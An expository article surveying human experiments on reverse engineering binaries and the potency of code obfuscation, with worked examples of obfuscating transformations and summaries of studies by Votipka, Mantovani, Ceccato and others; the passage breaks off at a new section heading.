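# Human studies of reverse engineering effort and obfuscation potency

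## Reverse engineering, obfuscation and how effort is measured

Reverse engineering is finding out what a program does, and how, without its source code or documentation. The analyst usually starts from a binary, the compiled file that a computer runs. Security researchers reverse engineer malware to learn what it does to an infected machine, and commercial products to find vulnerabilities. Competitors and software pirates use the same skills to copy an algorithm or remove a licence check. Developers who fear this can obfuscate a program before release by rewriting it so that it behaves as before but takes longer to understand. Malware authors also obfuscate their code to slow down analysts.

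How much obfuscation slows reverse engineering depends on the people reading the code, so researchers have observed analysts at work and timed volunteers on plain and obfuscated versions of the same program. More recent studies compare such human results with those of AI systems.

### What compilation removes

A programmer writes source code in a language such as C. The function below calculates a price of 20 per item, with 5 off for members. `member` is 1 for a member and 0 for anyone else.

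```c
int price(int quantity, int member) {
    int total = quantity * 20;
    if (member)
        total = total - 5;
    return total;
}
```

A compiler turns this into machine code, a series of numeric instructions for the processor to multiply the first value by 20, test the second, and jump past the subtraction if it is zero. The processor does not need the names `price` and `member`. Names, comments and much of the information about types often disappear, according to *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (2026), and loops and conditions become jumps between addresses. The compiler may also rearrange the program for speed, for instance by copying one function's body into another or deleting code that has no effect. *SoK* (2026), a review of source code recovery, explains that no tool can recover the original with certainty, because many different source texts can compile to the same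 binary.

Analysts have tools that undo part of this. A disassembler translates the bytes into assembly language, a readable notation for single machine instructions. A decompiler goes on from there. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, describe the usual sequence: the tool translates the instructions into a uniform intermediate language, works out where functions begin and which values are variables, rebuilds the conditions and loops, and prints the result as something close to C. IDA Pro and Ghidra are the best-known programs of this kind. For the pricing function, the output might look like this:

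```c
int sub_401130(int a1, int a2) {
    int v3 = 20 * a1;
    if (a2 != 0)
        v3 -= 5;
    return v3;
}
```

The arithmetic is all there, but nothing in the code shows that it concerns a price. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) notes that decompiled output is worse for larger programs, with placeholder types, invented names such as `uVar1` and many `goto` jumps. Tidy output can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues compiled a function that checks five numbers in turn and returns the position of the first one that is not above zero. The decompiler Angr produced a neat chain of conditions but typed the numbers as unsigned, which rules out negative values, so the recovered code gave wrong answers for negative inputs. Ghidra's version was awkward to read but correct.

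Reading code in this way is static analysis. Dynamic analysis means running the program and watching what it does, often in a debugger. A debugger pauses execution at a chosen instruction and displays the values in memory. An analyst who ran the pricing function with 3 items, once as a non-member and once as a member, would see 60 and 55, and could guess the discount without reading the code.

Compiled Java reveals more about its source code than compiled C does. In *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations*, the 1997 report that set the field's vocabulary, Collberg, Thomborson and Low pointed out that compiled Java keeps virtually all the information in the source. This led to their interest in obfuscation.

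### An attacker who holds the program

A person who has bought or downloaded a program has everything it needs to run and can inspect and alter it at leisure, unlike an eavesdropper on an encrypted message, who lacks the key. Researchers call this person a "man-at-the-end" attacker. In *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2024) write that such attackers can pause the program, run it inside a simulated computer or change its memory while it runs, and that they always succeed given enough time and resources.

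Collberg and colleagues describe a small developer, Alice, whose rival, Bob, wants her algorithms. Alice could keep the program on her own server and sell access to it, so that Bob never holds a copy, but every user would then depend on the network. She could encrypt the program, but if it decrypts itself in software, Bob can intercept the decrypted code. Her remaining option is obfuscation, which makes Bob's work harder but does not prevent it. Bob needs only a version that his own programmers can follow, not Alice's original source, and perhaps only for the small part of the program that interests him.

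The defender therefore tries to delay the attacker. According to *Empirical Assessment of the Code Comprehension Effort Needed to Attack Programs Protected with Obfuscation* (Regano, Canavese and colleagues, 2025), an attack that could eventually have succeeded may still fail, either because the expected reward no longer justifies the effort or because a new version of the software appears and the attacker has to start almost from scratch. If a publisher earns most of a game's income in its first month, for example, copy protection that takes six weeks to remove is good enough. With malware, the author is the defender and wants to slow analysts down until the malware has earned enough money or done enough damage.

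### Five transformations of one function

An obfuscated program must give the same output as the original whenever the original finishes normally, but Collberg and colleagues allow it to be slower and larger. The pricing function is short enough to show what the main techniques do.

Identifier renaming replaces meaningful names with meaningless ones. The compiler has usually done this already in a binary, so the technique matters most for Java and other languages whose compiled form keeps names.

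```c
int a(int b, int c) {
    int d = b * 20;
    if (c)
        d = d - 5;
    return d;
}
```

An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome the obfuscator knows in advance but a reader cannot easily see. It serves to add false branches:

```c
int price(int quantity, int member) {
    int total = quantity * 20;
    int q = quantity, r = quantity + 1;
    if (member) {
        if (q * q * r * r % 4 == 0)
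            total = total - 5;
        else
            total = total * 3;
    }
    return total;
}
```

One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so the product of their squares is always divisible by 4 and the tripling never happens. A reader who misses this has to account for a surcharge that is never applied.

Control-flow flattening cuts the function into blocks and puts them all at the same level, under a dispatcher that picks the next one to run:

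```c
int price(int quantity, int member) {
    int total, next = 2;
    while (1) {
        switch (next) {
            case 4: return total;
            case 7: total = total - 5; next = 4; break;
            case 2: total = quantity * 20;
                    next = member ? 7 : 4; break;
        }
    }
}
```

The order of the blocks on the page no longer shows the order in which they run. To recover that order, the reader has to follow the value of `next` from 2 to 7 or 4.

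Merging variables packs two values into one. Collberg and colleagues put one 32-bit number in the upper half of a 64-bit number and another in the lower half, which amounts to multiplying the first by 2^32 (4,294,967,296) and adding the second. Here `z` holds both `member` and `total`, for positive quantities:

```c
int price(int quantity, int member) {
    long long z = 4294967296 * member + quantity * 20;
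    if (z >= 4294967296)
        z = z - 5;
    return z % 4294967296;
}
```

For 3 items and a member, `z` starts at 4,294,967,356, drops by 5, and leaves a remainder of 55. The membership test has become a comparison with a very large number.

Virtualization, which Collberg and colleagues call table interpretation, translates the code into instructions for an invented machine and ships an interpreter for that machine with the program:

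```c
int code[] = {1, 20, 2, 5, 3};

int price(int quantity, int member) {
    int v = quantity, i = 0;
    while (1) {
        switch (code[i]) {
            case 1: v = v * code[i + 1]; i += 2; break;
            case 2: if (member) v = v - code[i + 1];
                    i += 2; break;
            case 3: return v;
        }
    }
}
```

The pricing rule is now the list of five numbers in the first line, and a decompiler shows only the interpreter. An analyst has to learn what 1, 2 and 3 mean before they can read the pricing rule from the list. A real obfuscator can generate a different instruction set for each part of a program.

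### Potency, resilience, stealth and cost

Potency is the degree to which a transformation makes a program harder for a person to understand. If P is the original program, P' the obfuscated one and E the effort of understanding, Collberg and colleagues define it as

potency = E(P') / E(P) − 1

If a function takes a reader 20 minutes to understand in its plain form and 120 minutes after obfuscation, the potency is 120/20 − 1 = 5. The obfuscation added five times the original effort, so the task takes six times as long. A potency of 0 means no added difficulty.

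A transformation that holds up well against people may hold up badly against programs written to undo it. Resilience measures how well it withstands such programs, combining the work of building an automatic deobfuscator with the time and memory the deobfuscator needs. Renaming gets the highest grade, "one-way", because the original names are gone. De Sutter (2025) objects in *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* that machine learning can now propose useful replacements. In *Breaking Abstractions and Unstructuring Data Structures* (1998), Collberg, Thomborson and Low rated virtualization very high in potency but rather low in resilience, because a tool could replace each invented instruction with the ordinary code that carries it out.

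Stealth, added in 1998, is how well the new code blends in with the rest of the program. Cost is the extra running time and memory. Renaming adds neither, while each layer of virtualization slows the code by a factor of roughly ten to a hundred, so developers reserve virtualization for small, sensitive sections.

Potency and resilience are harder to separate in practice. De Sutter observes that human analysts always work on the output of some tool, never on the raw bits of a binary. When an obfuscation makes a decompiler's output worse, it slows the analyst too, and measuring how long the analyst takes cannot separate that delay from the difficulty of the code itself.

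### From complexity metrics to human experiments

Collberg and colleagues originally defined E as a measure of code complexity, not as a time. They admitted that any measure of obscurity would be vague, because obscurity depends on human cognition, so they substituted existing software engineering formulas that count operators, conditions or levels of nesting. Programmers use these formulas to keep code simple, but an obfuscator could aim to raise the scores. A computer can apply the formulas before and after a transformation, without any human participants.

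The pricing function shows how potency can fail to match the difficulty for a reader. Cyclomatic complexity, a common metric, is the number of decision points plus one. The plain function scores 2 and the version with the opaque predicate scores 3, for a potency of 0.5. Adding `if (1 > 2)` would also give 0.5, though a reader can dismiss it at a glance. Renaming leaves the score at 2, for a potency of 0, even though the reader has lost every original name. The measure's inventors introduced resilience partly to discount conditions like `1 > 2`, and they conceded that none of the formulas include comments or identifiers.

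De Sutter adds that it is unclear what to measure. The obfuscator's source, the disassembly and the decompiled code can give three different scores for one program, and attackers skip most of the program. Later experiments examined whether the scores predict human difficulty at all.

Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2008), in *Towards Experimental Evaluation of Code Obfuscation Techniques*, proposed measuring people directly by giving them attack tasks on clear and obfuscated code and comparing the results. This approach is more convincing because claims about potency are claims about people, but it is expensive. Each experiment covers a few programs and a few techniques, and Regano and colleagues warn that results do not easily generalize to larger applications or other protections. Most participants are students because professional attackers are rare, costly and often unwilling to work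 under observation. Of the 571 papers on software protection that De Sutter and colleagues surveyed, 20 reported experiments with people.

### Measuring what people do

An observational study records how analysts work, through interviews, screen recordings or tool logs, without changing their conditions. It can show which functions experts open first, but not whether a particular obfuscation delayed them, because nobody did the same task without it. A controlled experiment changes one thing and compares the results. In the design of Ceccato and colleagues, each participant attacked two Java programs, one clear and one obfuscated, in two laboratory sessions. The researchers used four groups to cover the possible orders and pairings of program and treatment, and spread stronger and weaker students evenly among them, so that differences due to practice or ability would not be mistaken for an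 effect of obfuscation.

The simplest outcome measure is the success rate, the share of attempts that reach a correct result within the time limit. Some studies instead compare odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. If 80% of attempts succeed on clear code and 50% on obfuscated code, the odds are 4 and 1, and the odds ratio is 4.

Time is the obvious measure of delay, but failed attempts complicate it. Regano and colleagues counted only the minutes of successful attempts, because most people who failed had worked until the time limit. This rule is sensible, but it drops the slowest people from the average. For example, ten people might all solve a clear program in 30 minutes, while only three solve the obfuscated one, in 40 minutes, and seven run out of time at 70. Counting only the successful times gives a potency of about 0.33, far less than the true delay, so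 time needs to be read together with success rate.

One way to combine correctness and time is to divide the number of correct answers by the minutes spent. Three correct answers in an hour make 0.05 per minute. For open-ended work, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, asked analysts to write up how a binary worked and how to obtain a secret from it. Each write-up received an understanding score from 0 to 8, with up to seven points for specific discoveries, such as naming an encryption algorithm, and 8 for a fully correct solution. Two researchers graded every write-up separately and agreed on 753 of 768 points. The understanding rate is this score divided by the minutes spent. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, reused the seven discoveries to grade AI agents, which are language models that operate the analysis tools on their own.

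Scoring analysts by points per minute can favor a shallow reading. An analyst who earns two points in 20 minutes scores 0.1 per minute, while one who earns all eight points in 100 minutes scores 0.08, even though only the second could carry out the attack.

Speed-up is human time divided by the time with AI, for the same task done to the same standard. An analyst who needs 120 minutes alone and 30 with a language model has a speed-up of 4. Potency subtracts 1 from its ratio but speed-up does not, so code that takes six times as long to analyze has a potency of 5, while a tool that cuts the time to a sixth gives a speed-up of 6. An agent that finishes in 5 minutes with half the discoveries does not have a speed-up of 24, because it has not met the same standard. Similarly, a doubled understanding rate may mean more points in the same time rather than the same points in half the time. If no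 person finishes the task, the human time is unknown, and the time limit gives only a lower bound on it.

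## How experienced reverse engineers work through a binary

Control-flow flattening delays an analyst only if the analyst has to read the flattened code, so how much an obfuscation slows analysts depends partly on how they decide what to read. When Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues published *RE-Mind* in 2022, they knew of only four earlier studies of how people reverse engineer.

### Overview, scanning and experiment

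The fullest account of the whole process comes from Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2020), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*. They interviewed 16 reverse engineers, each with at least three years of experience. Eleven mainly looked for vulnerabilities, four analyzed malware and one did both. Each participant chose a program they had recently reverse engineered, reopened the same tools and repeated the original steps on a shared screen. Three participants whose work was confidential used practice programs instead. The interviewer, who had six years of professional experience, asked why they took each step, what they expected to find and how they checked it. Sessions averaged 70 minutes, although the original work had taken from several hours to weeks.

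From the recordings the researchers derived a model with three phases, which they named overview, sub-component scanning and focused experimentation.

In the overview, the analyst knows little about how the program is organized and wants to find out where to look. Fifteen of the 16 analysts began by listing the program's text strings and its API calls, which are requests to the operating system or a library, for instance to open a file. Seven also ran the program to see what it did. One of them got a pop-up saying that the free version had limited features but saw nowhere to type an access code, so he guessed that the program checked its license over the web. He then searched the disassembly for the pop-up's text, because the license check was probably nearby. Many malware samples are packed, meaning that the file holds the code in a scrambled form that unscrambles itself only when it runs.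 The analyst has to unpack such a sample before its strings are useful.

In sub-component scanning, analysts skim the functions that looked promising and ask narrower questions, such as what a function does with its input or whether the program can ever reach a certain line. They rely on beacons, familiar patterns that let them guess what code does without reading every instruction. One malware analyst saw the addresses of several well-known websites, then calls that open a connection, then a check of the result, and concluded that the code was testing whether the computer was online. Another participant suspected that a program could read a memory location before anything had been stored there. He traced four routes through the function from the bottom up. Two wrote to the location, and the other two returned −1, which made the program exit, so he dropped the idea.

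Strings and API calls were the most common beacons, with 15 analysts using each. Thirteen also looked at the shape of the code. One of them, working on a router, concluded that a series of comparisons with constants checked the product model. Control-flow flattening destroys that shape but by itself leaves strings and API calls in place.

In focused experimentation, the analyst tests a specific hypothesis. Thirteen participants ran the code under chosen conditions, 12 of them in a debugger. One suspected that a piece of malware used Blowfish, a published encryption algorithm, so he downloaded an open-source version and ran both on a file of zeros. Matching output would mean that the malware used the algorithm unmodified. Another participant's sample checked for a debugger, so he changed the program to make the check always come back negative. Nine participants sometimes read the code line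 by line, either because it was short or because running it was too much trouble, as with the firmware of a cheap camera. Votipka and colleagues saw nobody read more than 50 lines this way.

The analyst uses the answers to guide further sub-component scanning, and alternates between scanning and experiments until they reach their goal. Analysts use mostly static methods in the early work and mostly dynamic ones in the experiments. Fourteen participants moved between static and dynamic tools at least once, usually copying addresses and values across by hand. Fourteen also renamed variables as they worked. After one analyst worked out that the function at address 40F880 read a file, he renamed it to reflect that and could recognize every later call to it.

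Experience mattered most in choosing what to look at. When nothing looked familiar, participants used rules of thumb, such as starting with the largest functions or ignoring a function with a hundred callers, which is probably a routine error check. The number of participants who mentioned a method gives only a rough idea of how common it is, because others may use it without mentioning it. For that reason, Votipka and colleagues made no statistical comparisons.

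### How far the phases hold

Nyre-Yu, Butler and Bolstad (2022), in *A Task Analysis of Static Binary Reverse Engineering for Security*, disputed the idea that analysts work in clear phases. They gave 12 analysts from one large company up to two hours to bypass the password and time checks in a small program that unlocks a device. Passing more than five command-line arguments would bypass the checks. The participants had IDA Pro and its decompiler but could not run the program, and they had to think aloud.

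The researchers sorted what participants said and did into seven activities, including forming hypotheses, testing them and renaming things. Participants kept switching between activities and returning to earlier ones, and the researchers found no common order. Gathering information made up 31.9% of everything the researchers categorized. About a quarter of that happened outside IDA Pro, mainly when participants looked up what standard functions do or reread the task description.

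This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Votipka and colleagues had already described scanning and experimentation as a loop. The program was also small and came with a written description of its behavior, so participants had little left to learn from an overview. They were not allowed to run it, which ruled out most of the usual experiments, and 11 of the 12 said they would have used dynamic analysis if they could. The phases still describe fairly well what an analyst is trying to learn at a given moment, but they don't show how much work remains. An analyst who has begun testing hypotheses may be nearly finished or may still have most of the program to analyze.

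*Decomperson* (Burk, Pagani and colleagues, 2022) uses far more data, though from an unusual task. In a 24-hour online contest, 188 people tried to write source code that would compile to exactly the same machine code as a given binary. They submitted 35,530 attempts at 23 programs, each showing what the player understood at that point. Players first wrote just enough code for the whole program to compile. They then worked on one function until it matched or they got stuck, and 82% of the edits the researchers could classify changed a single function.

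Burk and colleagues equate work on the whole program with overview and scanning, and work on single functions with focused experimentation, since each attempt tests a guess about the original source. The parallel is reasonable but loose, because the players had less searching to do: their starter code included empty versions of the functions to recover. The contest software also displayed results function by function, which may have encouraged players to work on one function at a time.

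Malware analysts depart further from the model, because many of them run the program before they read much of it. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 professionals from 18 companies for *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* and identified five common workflows, all of which include dynamic analysis. In the most common one, which eight people followed, the analyst runs the sample in an isolated environment and records the files, processes and network connections it creates. The analyst reads the code closely only later, and often only if running the sample has not revealed what it does. Three other analysts started with static analysis and ran samples only occasionally.

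Workload and obfuscation are two reasons to run a sample first. Many participants handled between 5 and 20 samples a week and could not study each one closely. Seven ran packed samples to get at the unpacked code, and one said it was "much easier to run it and let it decrypt itself." When the obfuscation was more sophisticated, four preferred dynamic analysis, while two skipped it if they already knew the technique.

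An obfuscation that makes code almost unreadable may delay such an analyst very little if they can still observe the malware's behavior by running it. An experiment that only lets people read the code could therefore overstate the delay, and with it the obfuscation's potency.

Hardware reverse engineers work on a netlist, a map of a chip's logic gates and the connections between them. In *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2020), Becker, Wiesen and colleagues trained students for 14 weeks and selected eight who had done well. They had to remove a hidden ownership mark from a circuit of 4,653 components, 30 of which carried the mark. The students took 254 minutes on average and the fastest took 169, while an outside expert took 162. Finding candidate components took 12% of the students' time, checking which of them carried the mark took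 58%, and removing it took 30%. Everyone went through these phases in the same order. However, the researchers counted a phase as complete when the participant's script had achieved a particular result, such as reading out all the marks, so their definitions partly guaranteed the order.

### What experts leave unread

Mantovani and colleagues recorded what people read instead of asking them about it. They built a website that resembles a disassembler and displays each function as a diagram of basic blocks. A basic block is a run of instructions that the processor always executes from top to bottom, with no jumps into or out of the middle. A function that counts the items in a list might look like this in assembly language:

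```
        mov  eax, 0          ; count = 0
next:   cmp  rdi, 0          ; is there another item?
        je   done            ; if not, stop
        add  eax, 1          ; count = count + 1
        mov  rdi, [rdi+8]    ; go to the next item
        jmp  next
done:   ret                  ; return the count
```

A real disassembly would not have the comments on the right. The function has four blocks: the first line, the comparison and the jump that follows it, the three lines that count an item and go back, and the last line. The website blurred every block except the one under the mouse pointer, so the software could log how long each person spent on each block.

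The researchers invited students who had taken a reverse engineering or binary analysis course at three universities, and players from nine top capture-the-flag teams, which compete to solve security puzzles. Of the 95 who responded, 72 solved both test programs, spending 272 hours in total. Participants had to work out what would make each program print a success message, without a decompiler, debugger or list of strings. One program was a server that printed the message when a third client connected. The other accepted a list of numbers and a letter, and printed the message only for certain inputs.

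Experts took 92 minutes on average for the two programs together, and novices took 340. The researchers widened this gap by defining experts partly by speed. They asked everyone how often they reverse engineered binaries, on a four-level scale. The slowest person in the top two levels took 172 minutes, and everyone who finished within that time was classed as an expert. The difference is still large when people are grouped by their answers alone. From the lowest level to the highest, the averages were 301, 233, 86 and 40 minutes, although only three people were in the top level.

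Experts saved time mostly by going back to the same code less often. The two programs had 155 blocks in total. The average expert made 1,368 visits to blocks and the average novice made 4,326. Dividing the average times by these numbers gives about 4 seconds per visit for experts and just under 5 for novices, so the number of visits accounts for most of the difference in time. Both groups typically moved on within a second or two of first seeing a block, but over the whole exercise a typical block took experts 16 seconds and novices 73.

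Experts also left more code unread. Only 94 of the 155 blocks were on the path to a solution. The median expert never opened 24 blocks, compared with 6 for the median novice. Experts dismissed about 22% of blocks after one look of under two seconds, compared with 7% for novices. *Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion* (2024), a survey of research on how people understand binaries, attributes experts' steadier progress to chunking, or grouping instructions into larger units. For example, someone who has seen many lists can read the whole loop in the counting function above as one unit.

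Surprisingly, experts did not spend a smaller share of their time on irrelevant code than novices did. In the list program, both groups spent between 8% and 9% of their time in functions unrelated to the solution. Novices spent nearly four times as many minutes in these functions as experts did, but their share was about the same because they were also much slower on the relevant functions.

The route through the program seems to matter less. Most people in both groups began at `main`, where the program starts, and followed the calls forward. A minority found the success message first and worked backward. A few novices, but no experts, went through the functions without regard to how they were connected. Mantovani and colleagues detected no effect of these choices on solution time. In the decompilation contest, Burk and colleagues found no significant difference in the order in which beginners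 and experts tackled functions.

Earlier experiments found that programmers reading source code often skim 70% of it in the first 30% of their time. In the recordings, only 36% of the experts did this with the binaries, compared with 69% of the novices, and the five fastest experts moved through the list program at a steady pace. These results are compatible with those of Votipka and colleagues, whose participants all looked for an overview. A program with 14 functions hardly needs an overview, the blurring made skimming awkward, and participants lacked the list of strings from which an overview usually starts.

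Complexity metrics that count instructions would have predicted these times badly. The correlation between a block's length and the total time people spent on it was only about 0.3 in both groups. Mantovani and colleagues identified 20 blocks that slowed several novices but not the experts, and 16 of them had fewer than six instructions. Many contained an uncommon instruction or accessed a data structure in memory.

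### One small program in 57 minutes

The list program accepts some numbers and one of three letters: `a` adds the numbers, `r` prints them in reverse, and `s` prints the success message if the numbers are sorted and there are at least four of them. The table gives the median minutes that Mantovani and colleagues recorded for each function, with the smaller functions added together.

| Part of the program | Experts | Novices |
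|---|---|---|
| `main`, where the program starts | 9.1 | 29.4 |
| Function that handles `s` | 5.7 | 18.2 |
| Check that the numbers are sorted | 10.4 | 28.9 |
| Count of the numbers | 3.5 | 12.0 |
| Five functions that set up the list | 23.9 | 104.0 |
| Five unrelated functions | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| Total | about 57 | about 210 |

A hypothetical analyst takes the median expert time on every part, in an order invented for this example. She starts with `main`, and after 9 minutes she knows that the program chooses between three operations. She looks briefly at the functions for `a` and `r`, finds nothing about success, and moves on. She spends less than 5 minutes in total on the unrelated code.

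She spends almost 6 minutes on the function for `s`, which leads her to two checks. She needs 10 minutes to establish that one of them walks along a chain of items and compares neighboring numbers. The other depends on a count, and she recognizes the counting loop in three and a half minutes. After about 33 minutes in total, she can already guess that `s` with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 will work.

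She spends the remaining 24 minutes reading the functions that turn the typed input into a list. She does this to check her guess, because the website does not let her run the program. At her own desk she could type in the numbers and see the message within seconds, so much of her 57 minutes is due to the rules of the experiment.

Novices spent half of their time on the same five functions. One of these functions only checks whether an input is a number, and novices took nearly five times as long on it as experts did. Mantovani and colleagues suggest that experts have seen such routines often enough to recognize them.

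### Why few of these times can serve as a baseline

These studies are observational, so they do not measure potency. Mantovani and colleagues left obfuscated code out of their tests because it would have required dynamic analysis that their website could not record.

The interview studies describe reverse engineers' habits but don't measure their performance. The 70 minutes in Votipka and colleagues' study is the length of an interview, and participants recalled from memory the hours or weeks that each demonstrated analysis had taken. People who retrace a finished analysis may also leave out dead ends they have forgotten. Yong Wong and colleagues also relied on analysts' accounts of their work, and some of those analysts had signed agreements that kept them from describing their employers' methods.

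Nyre-Yu and colleagues timed people on a fixed task. Four of the 12 found the flaw, in 73 minutes on average, but the researchers warn that thinking aloud affected the times and offer them only as a guide for planning future studies. The times can't simply be adjusted to remove this effect. Walendy, Becker and colleagues (2024) note in *I see an IC*, a later study of hardware reverse engineers, that experiments in other fields disagree on whether thinking aloud changes how people solve problems at all.

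Among the 12 participants, the four with more than ten years of reverse engineering experience all failed to find the flaw, while the four who found it had between two and ten years. This makes it uncertain who should count as "experienced". The group is too small to show that long experience is useless, and several participants were out of practice with IDA Pro. Still, the time measured for "experts" could depend heavily on which few of them volunteered.

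Burk and colleagues ran a contest with plenty of participants, but reaching its goal took more than understanding a program. The two best teams wrote versions of one program that passed every behavioral test, but neither could reproduce its machine code exactly. The time needed for a perfect match would include hours of adjusting source code to suit the compiler.

The times from Mantovani and colleagues come closest to a usable baseline, since 72 people solved the same two programs and gave answers that the researchers could check. But the averages leave out the 23 people who responded but did not solve both programs, and the blurred display slowed everyone down by an unknown amount. The researchers could not correct for the blurring because they could not record what people were reading without it.

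## Renamed identifiers and false branches: experiments on readable code

Ceccato and colleagues put their 2008 proposal into practice with Java programs. They knew of no earlier published experiment that compared attacks on plain and obfuscated code. An ordinary programmer can read decompiled Java, so students could act as attackers without first learning assembly language.

### A racing game and a chat program

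Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues reported two experiments on identifier renaming in *The Effectiveness of Source Code Obfuscation* (2009) and added three experiments with opaque predicates in *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency* (2013). In total, 74 students from three Italian universities and one in London attacked two small programs, a racing game of 1,215 lines and a chat program of 1,030.

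Each student attended two two-hour sessions and worked on a different program in each. They were given a short description of the program, its decompiled code and a programming environment with a debugger, and they could run the program. They first answered two questions about the code. For the game, they had to give the width in pixels of the entrance to the refueling area and find the lines that count completed laps. They then tried two attacks, changing the game so that a car could cut through the island in the middle of the track and so that its fuel never ran down. The chat program had similar tasks, such as sending messages to a chat room without entering it. The researchers used automated tests on the altered programs to determine which attacks had worked.

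The renaming tool gave classes, fields and methods random names. The opaque predicates tested whether two pointers led to the same item in a data structure that the program kept rearranging. One branch of each test held the real code, and the other held random, faulty code that never ran. These additions more than tripled the length of both programs.

An invented line from the game shows what each technique does to a reader:

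```java
// plain
fuel = fuel - consumption;

// renamed
x7f = x7f - q2c;

// with an opaque predicate
if (nodeA == nodeB)
    fuel = fuel - consumption;
else
    fuel = fuel - laps * 4;
```

A student who wants unlimited fuel can search the last version for `fuel` and delete both subtractions without working out which one runs. The same search does not find the line in the renamed version.

### What obfuscation did to the students' results

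The table compares the two versions of the code in each experiment, with the result for the first-named version on the left. Times are averages over correct answers and successful attacks only. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05), meaning that if the two versions were equally hard, chance would produce a gap at least this large less than one time in 20.

| Students | Versions compared | Questions correct | Minutes per correct answer | Attacks successful | Minutes per successful attack |
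|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 master's, Trento | Plain / renamed | 61% / 40% | 7.4 / 19.0* | 83% / 40%* | 11.4 / 14.8 |
| 22 PhD, Turin | Plain / renamed | 61% / 61% | 4.8 / 12.5* | 87% / 60%* | 4.5 / 9.9* |
| 16 master's, Sannio | Plain / predicates | 63% / 68% | 4.2 / 5.2 | 66% / 79% | 5.6 / 8.6* |
| 13 master's, Trento | Renamed / predicates | 36% / 52% | 19.3 / 17.8 | 75% / 75% | 11.5 / 11.3 |
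| 13 bachelor's, London | Renamed / predicates | 50% / 50% | 32.9 / 17.9* | 0% / 10% | none / too few |

Renaming identifiers made attacks less likely to succeed. The odds of a successful attack were about seven times higher on plain code for the master's students and about four times higher for the PhD students. Renaming did not significantly reduce the share of correct answers about the code, but those answers took about 2.6 times as long, which gives a potency of 1.6 in both groups.

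Based on average times for successful attacks, renaming had a potency of 1.2 among the PhD students but only 0.3 among the master's students. The lower figure is misleading because it leaves out the 60% of the master's students' attacks on renamed code that failed.

Opaque predicates had a smaller effect. Students completed attacks at least as often as on plain code but took about 50% longer, a potency of 0.54. They also took longer to answer questions, but the difference was not significant.

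Ceccato and colleagues also calculated efficiency, the number of correct results per minute. Among the PhD students, renaming cut efficiency from 0.15 to 0.06 for questions and from 0.24 to 0.07 for attacks, both with p below 0.01. Opaque predicates cut it from 0.19 to 0.16 for questions and from 0.18 to 0.13 for attacks, but neither drop was significant. In 2009, Ceccato and colleagues concluded from the renaming results that an attacker needs two to four times as long on obfuscated code. That overstates the delay, because efficiency also drops when people give wrong answers. Average times for correct results rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6.

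A publisher may care more about the fastest attacker than the average one, since one person who breaks a protection can share the method with others. Among the Trento master's students, the fastest correct answer to one question about the chat program took 1 minute on plain code and 25 on renamed code. Among the PhD students, the fastest times were 1 minute on plain code and 5 on renamed code. Their fastest times for opening the shortcut in the racing game were 1 minute on plain code and 10 on renamed code. But on two of the chat tasks, the fastest PhD student with renamed code beat the fastest with plain code. At most about 11 students worked on each version of each program, so one unusually quick person can change these ratios greatly.

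### How strong the case for renaming is

Ceccato and colleagues recommend renaming over opaque predicates. They were surprised that the simpler technique did better, but the evidence for this is weaker than the recommendation suggests. Only the last two experiments in the table compared the techniques directly. The only significant difference was that the London students took nearly twice as long to answer questions about renamed code as about code with opaque predicates. The two techniques did equally well against attacks by the Trento students, but the researchers counted only 20 of a possible 50 attempts, which probably leaves out people who ran out of time.

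The rest of the case comes from comparing separate groups. Renaming clearly reduced successful attacks in Trento and Turin, but opaque predicates did not in Sannio. However, the Sannio students were much quicker on plain code than the first Trento group, so the groups were not equally skilled. The tests of success rates also treated every task as a separate observation even though each student did several, which can make a result look more certain than it is. The results favor renaming but cannot show by how much.

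The students' questionnaires suggest that names might matter so much because they help an attacker find the relevant code. This fits the tasks, since an attacker who has found the fuel calculation needs to understand only a few lines of a thousand-line program. The first Trento group said that renaming made the relevant code harder to find, but not harder to understand or change. The PhD students found all three harder. Students with opaque predicates reported no extra difficulty with any of them.

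Another reason, according to Ceccato and colleagues, is that an attacker can run the program, see which branches execute and remove the rest. Attackers can do this, but the Sannio students did not report running or debugging the program more often when it contained opaque predicates. They may have ignored the false branches. The PhD students did report more debugging runs when names were missing, and they used the editor's renaming command more.

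The opaque predicates in the experiment may also have been easier to deal with than those used in practice. Existing tools inserted them into compiled Java in a way that made decompilers fail, which would have left the students with nothing to read, so Ceccato and colleagues added them to the source code instead. Their result applies to false branches that a decompiler can handle. An obfuscator that also breaks the decompiler could cause a much longer delay.

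### Programming experience

Ceccato and colleagues observed in 2009 that renaming identifiers narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students, but the statistical evidence was weak. The narrowing on comprehension questions had a p-value of 0.074 when they grouped students by exam grades, and it was not significant for either kind of task when they compared PhD and master's students.

*Programming Experience Might Not Help in Comprehending Obfuscated Source Code Efficiently* (Hänsch, Schankin and colleagues, 2018) reports a partial replication of this work with 66 university students and two obfuscation methods. Both methods made the code harder to understand. Experienced programmers did better overall, but their advantage shrank considerably on obfuscated code. The researchers found that some obfuscation significantly impedes comprehension even when tools exist to reverse it, and they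 saw this as the first empirical support for treating potency and resilience as separate properties.

The gap between experts and novices can narrow without skill mattering less. Suppose an expert gets 0.20 correct answers per minute and a novice 0.10, and obfuscation halves both rates. The gap falls from 0.10 to 0.05, but the expert is still twice as efficient. In the 2009 results for comprehension questions, the PhD students' rate fell from 0.15 to 0.06 and the master's students' from 0.08 to 0.02. The gap narrowed, but the PhD students went from about twice as efficient to about three times as efficient. For attacks, both the difference and the ratio shrank. The PhD students' rate was 0.24 on plain code and 0.07 on renamed code, while the master's students' was 0.14 and 0.06.

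If experience matters less on obfuscated code, student results would be more representative of professional attackers than one might expect, but none of these experiments included professionals.

### Predicting what a short function returns

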